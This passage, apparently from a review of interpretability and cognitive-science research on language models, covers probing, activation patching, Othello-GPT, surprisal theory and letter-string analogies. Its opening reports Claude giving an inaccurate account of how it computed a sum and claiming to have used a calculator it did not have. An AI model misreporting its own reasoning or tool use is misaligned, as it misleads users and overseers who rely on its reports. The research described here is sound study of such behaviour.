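When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. But when they traced the computation, they had found something quite different. Anthropic suggested that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of getting the answer directly.

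Psychologists have found similar mismatches in people. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using general theories about plausible causes, and that outside observers tend to give the same explanations.

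Claude's answer fits this pattern, because carrying the one is what almost anyone would guess. However, "How did you get that?" can also be a request to justify the answer, and the school method is a good justification. A model's accounts of its methods are also sometimes true. In another example, Claude's written working included the square root of 0.64, and the researchers' trace indicated that it did calculate the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none and appeared to be guessing.

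*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes a more systematic test that compares models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities they assign to text. A model's answers could match its own probabilities just because most models have learned similar things. But if a model had special access to its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near twin, such as a copy trained from different random starting weights. The study found no such advantage. The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with observers, but it concerns what models know about language, not how they calculate.

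### Looking for the carry in Olmo 3

Claude's account might be true of a model that writes out its working, since such a model can write down a carried digit and use it in the next column. Dalton (2026) studied this possibility in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of post-training. One copy had learned only from demonstrations, a second had also learned from preferences, and the final copy had gone through reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that could be checked.

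Written working did affect the answers. On problems where the final copy finished its answer both with and without working, the working raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%. The final copy's working also helped the two earlier copies more than working written by either of them. Dalton also found ten problems that the demonstration-trained and final copies could both solve without working, but on which the demonstration-trained copy's working ended in a wrong answer. When given this faulty working, the demonstration-trained copy repeated the mistake all ten times and the final copy seven times.

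Dalton then looked for carries in the activations of these two copies. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, probes identified carries correctly 71–74% of the time, compared with 55–57% for always guessing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the working, the probes' accuracy was only 57–61%.

Even the higher figures are weak evidence that the model had calculated the carries, because the probes could have been picking up the size of the digits. If digits are random, someone who knows only one of the two digits in a column can predict with 75% accuracy whether they add up to 10 or more. For example, a 9 reaches 10 or more with nine of the ten possible partners, and a 1 with only one. Dalton balanced the problems by their number of carries, so the 75% figure does not apply exactly.

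A stronger test is to change the carry and see whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, the answers to 1234 + 2341 = 3575 and 1238 + 2347 = 3585 both end in 5, but only the second sum carries a 1 into the tens column. If an intervention transferred only this carry from the second problem to the first, the model should answer 3585 instead of 3575. Dalton used pairs of this kind.

Dalton first pushed the activations in the direction that the probes had found, but this made the predicted answer no more likely than pushing them in random directions did. Dalton next used a learned intervention, which trained on 1,024 example pairs to find the part of the activations to swap. It produced the predicted answer on 1 of 64 new pairs (1.6%) for the demonstration-trained copy and 8 of 64 (12.5%) for the final copy. It swapped about half of the activations' 4,096 dimensions, and in the demonstration-trained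 copy it changed other digits of the answer in more than a third of cases.

Dalton used activation patching on 64 pairs, replacing the activations for the eight tokens just before the model worked on the relevant column. The patched model never produced the predicted answer. It ranked the predicted digit above the original one in 42% of cases, and the average effect was close to zero.

Dalton offers several explanations for these failures, which the experiments cannot distinguish. The carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the interventions covered, or the model may represent it in a non-linear form that these methods miss. The interventions may also have been in the wrong places, or training may have failed to find a swap that would have worked. All the experiments used one family of models, so results might differ for other families.

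The model also may not use carries the way the school method does. If Olmo combined a rough total with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to, the two would determine whether there had been a carry. A probe might then recover the carry even though no later step used it. An intervention would have to change the rough total to change the answer.

The written working may also have made the carry harder to change, because the model can get a carry stated in the text from there even after a patch has altered the activations. Dalton found some support for this by preventing the final copy from attending to parts of the working. Blocking a statement that used a carry changed the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random statement. Blocking both that statement and the one that calculated the carry was significantly more disruptive than blocking a random pair, though it also affected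 other digits.

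## Sentence structure and game boards: decoding internal states with probes

Researchers who look for a carry in a network's activations know what a carry is and when one should occur. Grammatical structure is harder to look for, because linguists disagree about which structures people build as they read. But they agree about many of the consequences of those structures, such as which verb form goes with which noun, and these are easy to test.

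### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences with a single difference that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". In 1991 the psychologists Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller asked people to complete sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinets". People sometimes continued with a plural verb, more often when the noun nearer the verb was plural.

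To test a language model, a researcher gives it the opening words and compares the probabilities of the two verbs. The model passes if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to two words without asking it a question about grammar, which would also test its ability to discuss grammar. They often report the result as surprisal, −log₂ P(word | context), which is higher for less expected words. If "are" had a probability of 0.20 and "is" had 0.01, their surprisals would be 2.3 and 6.6 bits. Both words can be unlikely, since only their relative probability matters.

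*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay by John Hewitt, cites two 2018 studies in which language models usually preferred the correct verb even when other nouns came between it and the subject. So those models were not just matching the verb to the nearest noun. But several other rules would also pass many of the tests, as the table shows.

| Opening words | Verb by nearest noun | Verb by first noun | Correct verb |
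|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are | are |
| Behind the cabinets, the key | is | are | is |
| Behind the cabinets, the key to the drawers | are | are | is |

A model that gets all three right must be using a better method than either of these rules. It might be identifying the subject, or it might be picking the first noun that does not follow a preposition, which also works in all three cases. Each new kind of sentence rules out some shortcuts, but nobody can list every possible shortcut.

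Some older networks did learn shortcuts. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* describes a 2018 experiment that trained networks to turn statements into questions. For "The dog will run", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the right question. For "The dog that can bark will run", the same rule incorrectly gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" The networks had learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 other researchers trained networks on the same data with a different objective, and these learned the rule based on sentence structure. The two kinds of network would give the same answers to simple sentences.

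### Looking for a tree in the word vectors

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are", ignoring both "the"s, the links form a chain: are – keys – to – cabinet. The words "cabinet" and "are" are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, while "keys" is one link from "are". A network that represented these distances could use them to choose the right verb.

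Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for such distances in ELMo and BERT, two language models of the time. ELMo learned to predict neighbouring words and BERT to fill in missing ones, and neither received parse trees in training. The structural probe is a single matrix B, the same for every sentence, which transforms the word vectors. Hewitt and Manning trained it so that the squared distance

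d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

would be as close as possible to the number of links between words i and j. Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's activations for the two words. To calculate the distance, we subtract one vector from the other, multiply the result by B, and add up the squares of the numbers that come out.

Suppose the transformed vectors for the example were:

- are: (0, 0, 0)
- keys: (1, 0, 0)
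- to: (1, 1, 0)
- cabinet: (1, 1, 1)

The squared distance from "are" to "keys" is 1, and from "are" to "cabinet" it is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Squared distances count the links because each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others. Ordinary distances could not do this for a word with three neighbours, because every two neighbours would have to be on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they worked better in practice.

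The original vectors also contain information about meaning and much else, which would distort the distances. B is used to pick out the part of the space where the tree is, if there is one.

Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on newspaper sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. For each new sentence, they joined the words by the set of links with the smallest total distance and compared this tree with the linguists' version. The probe recovered 82.5% of the links from the best layer of BERT's larger version and 77.0% from ELMo. Joining each word to the next would recover 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network layer, reached 59.8%. The probe also needed only a fraction of BERT's 1,024 dimensions, since allowing B to use more than 64 or 128 brought no further improvement.

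Hewitt's essay returns to the agreement test with a few sentences in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. The trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but they kept the subject and verb close together. They did so even when the sentence contained the wrong verb form, so BERT was probably not just matching singular nouns with singular verbs. These sentences were only illustrations, and BERT's input already included the verb, which a next-token predictor would have to choose.

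### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A researcher trains a probe on correct answers, so a powerful enough probe could learn grammar by itself, using the activations only to identify the words in the sentence. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of some image-captioning systems, which consist of a fixed image network and a language model trained to write captions from that network's activations. The language model is in effect an enormous probe, but its fluent sentences are no evidence that the image network represents English grammar.

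In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure the problem. They created a second version of the part-of-speech labelling task in which each word received one of the 45 possible labels at random and kept it in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo could not have learned these labels, because the researchers had made them up. A probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

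They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task alone. The random labels show that the large neural network could have reached much of its score by memorising words, and that even the linear probe memorised a lot. Memorising is especially likely to help on the real task because most English words are usually used as only one part of speech.

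Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to identify, rather than from representing parts of speech better.

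Hewitt and Manning used baselines instead of random labels, for a similar purpose. If the structural probe could learn to parse from any informative vectors, it should have done well on ELMo's basic word vectors, which contain no information about context. With those vectors, the probe did worse than the simple chain.

These controls help establish that the information comes from the model, but the model may still not use it. For example, Dalton's probes detected carries in Olmo 3, but changing the carry information they found rarely changed the answer as expected.

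### Removing and replacing information

One way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction a (a vector of length 1), a researcher can delete that part of each activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·a)a.

Other directions may contain the same information, so the researcher trains a new probe on what is left, deletes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this to BERT and measured how much its accuracy at filling in missing words dropped. They compared this drop with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

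Deletion is an imprecise test. It may remove other information that shares those directions, and it can leave traces that only a non-linear probe would find. It also produces activations that may never occur normally.

A more specific test replaces the information, as in activation patching. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, did this with sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place. In "I wonder who the man liked", "who" is the filler, and it leaves a gap after "liked", where the object would normally go, so the sentence can end there. "I wonder if the man liked" has no filler, so the model should predict an object such as "him".

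Most linguistic theories treat many such constructions as having something in common. In "It was the boy that the man liked", which linguists call a cleft, "the boy" is the filler. Boguraev and colleagues studied seven constructions in three Pythia models, open language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search, a method based on a formal theory of causal abstraction, which learns a direction a and then makes the following change:

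b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a.

Here s comes from a source sentence with a filler, and b comes from the same position in a base sentence without one. The formula is like the one for deletion, except that it sets b's value along a to the source's value instead of zero. If s·a is 3 and b·a is −1, it adds 4 in the direction a and changes nothing else. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns the direction that best makes the model continue the base sentence as it would the source.

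As with probes, a trained intervention could learn to produce the desired output without finding anything the model normally uses. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others. For example, a direction learned from "I wonder who" sentences should make the model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as complete. They also tested the directions on two controls. One was subject–verb agreement, which links distant words but has no gap. The other had the same continuations as the filler-gap sentences, but the choice between them depended on whether the verb takes an object.

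The directions transferred to constructions they had not been trained on, and had much less effect on the controls. This suggests that the Pythia models use similar representations for different filler-gap sentences, which minimal pairs alone could not have established. The results were less tidy than a single grammatical rule would predict, however:

- **Animacy.** Transfer was stronger when both fillers were people or both were things. Linguists do not usually give this distinction a role in how the constructions work.
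- **Frequency.** Directions learned from common constructions tended to work on rarer ones, though with exceptions. Relative clauses were the most common construction but transferred poorly to the others.
- **Clauses.** Directions learned from sentences with one clause worked less well when the gap was in a second clause. The effect fell at the first verb and only partly recovered by the last.

Boguraev and colleagues do not treat these irregularities as proof that the models lack grammar, because human grammar may have similar ones. The study also used only English sentences built from templates.

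The Pythia models were trained on far more words than any child hears. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the same method to a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by the age of 12. They found evidence that questions and topicalisation, a rare construction ("This robot, the student made"), share a mechanism, but this mechanism varied with the particular words. Children seem to be sensitive to filler-gap structure by about 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that the model still needed far more data than a person, and that learners probably need some built-in biases specific to language.

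### A board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers looking for sentence structure have to compare a model's activations with structures that linguists have proposed, whereas the position in a board game after any series of moves is a matter of fact. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between a newly placed disc and another of their own, the trapped discs change colour.

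Each transcript was a list of squares such as "A4", and the model learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from games in which players chose at random among the legal moves, so it learned which moves were legal but not which were good. Its top prediction was almost always legal, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

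The transcripts record where players put their discs but not what colour the discs are now, and some discs change colour many times. Li and colleagues used probes to see whether they could read the current board from the activations. A non-linear probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same network before training. A linear probe was wrong about more than 20%.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe decoded a slightly different board, for example one where a black disc had become white. If the model chose its moves using this representation, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board. They counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average fell from 2.68 mistakes without the edit to 0.12 with it. Edits also worked for boards that no series of legal moves could produce. This is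 much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because editing the representation changed the model's behaviour as expected.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probe had failed. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each disc as black or white. A linear probe was almost perfectly accurate when trained instead to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could also change the model's representation of a disc's owner by adding a vector to the activations.

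The model had to predict moves for both players, so ownership was a more useful way to describe the board than color. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. A more complex probe can combine ownership and turn in this way, but a linear probe cannot, because it gives each activation a fixed weight and adds the results, while the color that "mine" refers to changes with every turn. The first linear probe therefore failed because the researchers had labeled the discs by color. Someone who stops after such a failure could easily conclude that a representation does not exist when it does.

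Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that did not need labelled boards, and found that the models had learned similar features. The result therefore does not depend on one small network. However, these models learned Othello from a vast number of complete games in which every move obeyed simple rules, whereas ordinary text gives a much less complete record of the world.

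### Good predictions without a coherent map

A model can nearly always predict a legal move without keeping track of everything that matters. In Connect Four, a program that ignores the board and picks any column will make legal moves until columns start to fill up. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued that a better test should compare the continuations a model allows after different histories. The model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and at least one different continuation after two that lead to different situations.

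Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. By the usual standards, the models seemed to have learned the map. But they often treated two routes to the same intersection as if they led to different places. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's directions and found streets that do not exist and connections that would have needed flyovers. When just 1% of streets were closed, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

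Models trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes, probably because their training data covered more of the ways streets connect. Vafa and colleagues found a similar difference in Othello, where a model trained on random games did well on their tests but one trained on championship games did badly. Othello-GPT's success therefore depends partly on training data that few real activities would provide.

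In 2025 a group led by Vafa applied a different test to planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets. If it had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation, that small amount should have been enough for it to predict the forces correctly. Instead, the formula that best described its force predictions made no physical sense and changed from one set of solar systems to another.

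This is less surprising given that Kepler described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a model trained only to predict positions doesn't need to represent forces. When the group gave Othello models new tasks, the models tended to treat two boards as alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the discs differed. A model may use only the parts of its internal state that its training objective requires.

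The two sets of findings are compatible. Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board showed that the model used it to choose legal moves, but not that the model could use it for anything else. A model that performs badly after further training may still contain the relevant information in a form that the new training did not use. At the computational level, learning the rules of the game is different from learning what is needed to continue the transcript, but the results of nearly all ordinary prediction tests are consistent with both.

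### Word probabilities and human reading

Researchers also use the word probabilities from minimal pairs to explain how people read. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that a word takes more effort the less expected it is:

difficulty = −a log P(word | context) + b,

where a is a positive constant and b is a baseline that can vary with the context. Halving a word's probability should therefore always add the same amount of reading time. Levy showed that surprisal can be understood as the amount by which a word changes the reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Its supporters generally place the theory at Marr's computational level.

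Researchers use language models to estimate the probabilities readers assign to words, which can't be observed directly. In ordinary text, people spend longer on words with high surprisal, meaning those the model considered improbable. But in 2023 Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that, beyond a certain size, models that were better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times. Language models also greatly underestimate how much people slow down at "fell" in "The horse raced past the barn fell", where readers discover that "raced" was not the main verb.

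In July 2026 two papers criticised the practice on different grounds. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, argue that surprisal taken from a large language model is not a computational-level theory. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, three small models that researchers often treat as interchangeable. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated strongly (0.92). To see how the models arrived at these probabilities, the researchers converted each layer's activations into word predictions. Pythia's early layers produced mostly fragments of code and punctuation, and real words appeared later. GPT-2 produced mostly real words from the start. RoBERTa began with words, lost them in the middle layers and recovered them at the end.

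These differences are a weak argument against a computational-level theory, which is supposed to hold for systems that work in different ways. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that such a theory should state which properties of the system matter regardless of the procedure it uses, and that nobody can extract these properties from an opaque model. Their stronger objection is that many researchers compare dozens of models and keep the one that best fits the reading times, without saying why a reader should resemble it.

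They also note that in 2025 the maintainers of a popular collection of reading times announced that the original data had been misaligned by one word. More than 120 papers had cited the collection, and many had reported good fits. A good fit is not very informative if surprisal can appear to explain the effort of reading a word when the measurement belongs to the word next to it.

Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, agrees that surprisal theory is a computational-level account but thinks the objection to opaque models would count against almost any way of measuring such a theory. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, Cotterell adds, never define what makes a transformer opaque and an older probabilistic grammar transparent. Cotterell's own complaint is that the theory fits any possible result. For any set of difficulties d, we can define a language model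 q by

q(word | context) = exp(−d(word | context)) / Z(context),

where Z is the sum of exp(−d) over all the words that could come next. Suppose only two words are possible, with difficulties of 1 and 3. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and surprisals (using natural logarithms) of about 0.13 and 2.13. The surprisals differ by 2, just as the difficulties do, and the baseline b makes up the remaining 0.87. If we swap the difficulties, a different language model fits just as well. Under mild conditions, such a model always exists.

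The theory therefore makes predictions only if researchers choose the language model for reasons unrelated to reading times. Cotterell thinks that for two decades they implicitly had such a reason, because they assumed that the right model was the one that best matched the text people produce. Under this assumption, better language models should predict reading better, but Oh and Schuler's result suggests that they do not. The evidence may not be so decisive. Cotterell mentions a 2025 study in which the middle layers of larger models still matched reading times well, and says that models of conversation might behave differently from models of web text.

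Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, had already built something close to Cotterell's construction. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for misleading sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Before this training, the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted 7% to 19% of the slowdown just after the structure becomes clear, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it predicted 73% to 83% on sentences it had not seen. It also predicted reading times for ordinary text better, though it became worse at predicting the text itself.

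Earlier researchers had taken the failure on such sentences as evidence that readers need a separate process to repair their first interpretation. Yoshida and colleagues showed that a different set of probabilities could account for most of the slowdown, but they recognize that if researchers can always retrain the language model when it fails, no reading experiment can refute the theory.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the limits of this flexibility on a difference in reading times that most psychologists attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", although the verb is more predictable in the first. Retraining on such sentences captured at most 22% of the difference and usually made predictions for ordinary text worse. This suggests that retraining may not be able to fit every such difference,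 though they acknowledge that more data might change that.

A defender could reply with Anderson's argument that a well-adapted reader should expect what is common in the environment, and could attribute any remaining errors to limited memory. Cotterell welcomes this reply if independent evidence supports the limits. In 2022 Michael Hahn and colleagues came close to meeting this condition. They assumed that readers remember only part of the earlier text, worked out which parts are best to remember when capacity is limited, and confirmed their predictions in three experiments with nested clauses. But the probabilities still came from GPT-2, and nobody has given an independent reason why a reader's expectations should match that model's.

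## Letter-string analogies: behavioural tests and their controls

The reading studies used a model's probabilities to predict what people do. Other researchers have given people and language models the same problems and compared their scores. A gap in the scores can come from the test conditions as well as from a difference in ability. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued for several years about which of these explains the gaps on letter-string analogies.

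In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters changes into another, and the solver makes the same change to a new string. If abc becomes abd, most people say that ijk should become ijl. Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in 1985 to study analogy with as little background knowledge as possible. They have no single correct answer. For example, ijd also follows a rule ("change the last letter to d"), though few people prefer it.

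### GPT-3 against undergraduates

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote a new set of these problems and gave them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The problems used six kinds of change:

- **Extend:** a b c d → a b c d e
- **Successor:** a b c d → a b c e
- **Predecessor:** b c d e → a c d e
- **Remove a repeated letter:** a b b c d → a b c d
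- **Fix the sequence:** a b c w e → a b c d e
- **Sort:** a d c b e → a b c d e

In harder versions, the new string differed from the example in other ways, such as having doubled letters or a reversed order. Some versions used words instead of letters, so that "cold, cool, warm" should become "cold, cool, hot".

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If half of the students solved a problem, GPT-3 would have about a 64% chance of solving it. The types of problem that were difficult for the students also tended to be difficult for GPT-3 (a correlation of 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without direct training on such tasks.

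### New alphabets

The sequence "a b c d e" is very common in text, so GPT-3 might have relied on its familiarity, much as GPT-4 did better on common ciphers than on rare ones. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for this with counterfactual tasks, which change an assumption of the original task but keep the reasoning the same. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on both versions.

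In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) tested GPT-3 on letter-string problems with a shuffled alphabet and larger steps between letters. People's accuracy stayed high, but GPT-3's fell sharply except on problems that required removing a repeated letter, which a solver can do without knowing the order of the alphabet.

In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and for each of these numbers they made seven alphabets and wrote 420 problems. They also made two alphabets out of symbols. The prompt always included the alphabet. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people recruited online. Each person got 14 problems.

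People did about equally well with every kind of alphabet. The models did worse when the letters were reordered and worse still when symbols replaced them. Across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The models could mostly follow the order of a new alphabet. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next in one, it was right at least 99% of the time.

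They later extended the study to 263 people and harder problems in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). The table gives accuracy by the number of extra differences, such as doubling or reversal, between the example and the new string.

| Extra differences | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
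| 2 | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

People kept their accuracy across alphabets only on the easy problems. When problems had one extra difference, they also did much worse on symbols. With three, both people and models did badly on every alphabet, so a new alphabet could not lower their accuracy much further.

### One item worked through

Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, which later studies reused, runs

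xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

Suppose that, in this alphabet, q a h v becomes q a h m. What should k w b f become? The first three letters stay the same and the last changes from v to m. The next two letters after v are g and m, so the last letter has moved forward two places. The next two letters after f are z and t, so the answer is k w b t.

Several wrong answers are possible, and they suggest different mistakes:

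- k w b z moves the last letter one place instead of two.
- k w b h moves it two places in the ordinary alphabet.
- k w b m follows the rule "change the last letter to m".

Only k w b h suggests that the solver fell back on a familiar sequence, but all three answers count equally as errors in an accuracy score. Lewis and Mitchell sorted samples of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors fitted some alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The GPT models more often applied a rule that did not fit the example.

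### Does the new alphabet test counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in a list, which language models of the time did badly. When they asked GPT-4 for the interval between two letters in the shuffled alphabet, using intervals from −2 to 2, it was right 10.8% of the time.

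The researchers then gave 99 people analogies with steps of one place and another 97 people analogies with steps of two. GPT-4 solved 21.7%, far fewer than people did. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to do so or that positions mattered. When told not to run code, this version solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Asking ordinary GPT-4 to reason in writing helped somewhat, but it still did worse than both people and the version with code.

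The errors reported in the 2024 preprint of this reply also suggest that counting was the difficulty. With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two. Nine of the 30 failures with steps of two were on the ten problems that asked it to extend a sequence. In those nine, it assumed the step was one instead of running code to measure it, and it solved the tenth after measuring the step. The researchers also tried a second shuffled alphabet, in case GPT-4 had seen the published problems in training, and the results were almost the same.

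Lewis and Mitchell objected that a solver can see what comes after f without knowing that f is the seventh letter, and that Hofstadter had meant the puzzles to avoid arithmetic. Running code also turns the unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, because the change from b f z t to b f z n becomes a change from 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10, and ordinary text contains plenty of number sequences. Webb and colleagues accept that the code does this, but point out that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms.

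The counting explanation works better for steps of two than for steps of one. To move one place, a model only has to find the letter in the prompt's alphabet and copy the letter after it. An induction head could do this, and GPT-4 almost always did it correctly when asked directly. Yet GPT-4 did badly on Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems, all of which used steps of one. A defender of the counting explanation could reply that the model must first notice that the example uses a step of one, and that GPT-4 was bad at judging intervals. The experiment with code doesn't distinguish between these views, because the code removed both the counting and the unfamiliar alphabet.

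Two of Lewis and Mitchell's other results are harder to attribute to trouble with counting. Webb and colleagues' original study included grids of digits with a blank in the bottom right corner, which the solver fills in by finding the pattern in the rows and columns. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. In another test, GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was more like a third. It chose correctly all 18 times when the right story came first, but only 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

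### Making the comparison fair

To infer competence from these scores, a researcher has to know what else affected them, including the choice of participants. On the simple problems with the ordinary alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than both Webb and colleagues' students and all three GPT models. Lewis and Mitchell paid participants $7, withheld payment from anyone who failed an attention check, and accepted only people with a perfect approval record on the recruitment site. The earlier finding that GPT-3 outperformed people therefore comes from a comparison with one group of students under one set of conditions.

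Giving people and models identical instructions is not always fair. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt that closely followed the instructions people received, including a worked example, but they chose a shorter prompt from Hodel and West because all three models did better with it. The longer prompt would have made the models look worse for a reason unrelated to analogy. Webb and colleagues' standard prompt told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas their participants could think for as long as they liked before typing.

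Lewis and Mitchell's human participants also had more chance to practise than the models. They solved six problems in each of two alphabets, so they could get used to each alphabet, while the models saw one problem per prompt. Andrew Lampinen made a similar criticism in 2024 of a study in which people handled nested sentences better than language models did. Only the people had been trained on the task. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, a large model did better than the people had. For letter strings, a researcher could either put earlier problems in the model's prompt or count only each person's first problem in each alphabet.

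In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested the same abilities in language models using tasks with more or fewer extra demands, and found that the more demanding tasks lowered scores most in smaller models. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with young children, who may fail a test because they cannot follow the question. A small model's failure on a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks the ability than a large model's failure on the same test.

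One way to reduce the demands is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to text instead of asking it questions. In 2023 Hu and Roger Levy found that these probabilities were a better guide to language models' linguistic knowledge than the models' answers to questions about words and sentences. The minimal-pair tests of grammar rely on such probabilities. A letter-string version could compare the probabilities of t, z, h and m after "k w b" to see whether t was a close second, which a single typed answer does not show. But the model would still have to work out the size of the step, which is the demand Webb and colleagues complained about.

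Defenders of the models can explain away any failure by finding another extra demand, just as critics can explain away any success by finding similar text in the training data. Webb and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring the demand separately, with the question about intervals. They did not show that GPT-4 solved the analogies whose intervals it judged correctly and failed the rest, which would have been much stronger evidence.

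### From tokens to variables and back

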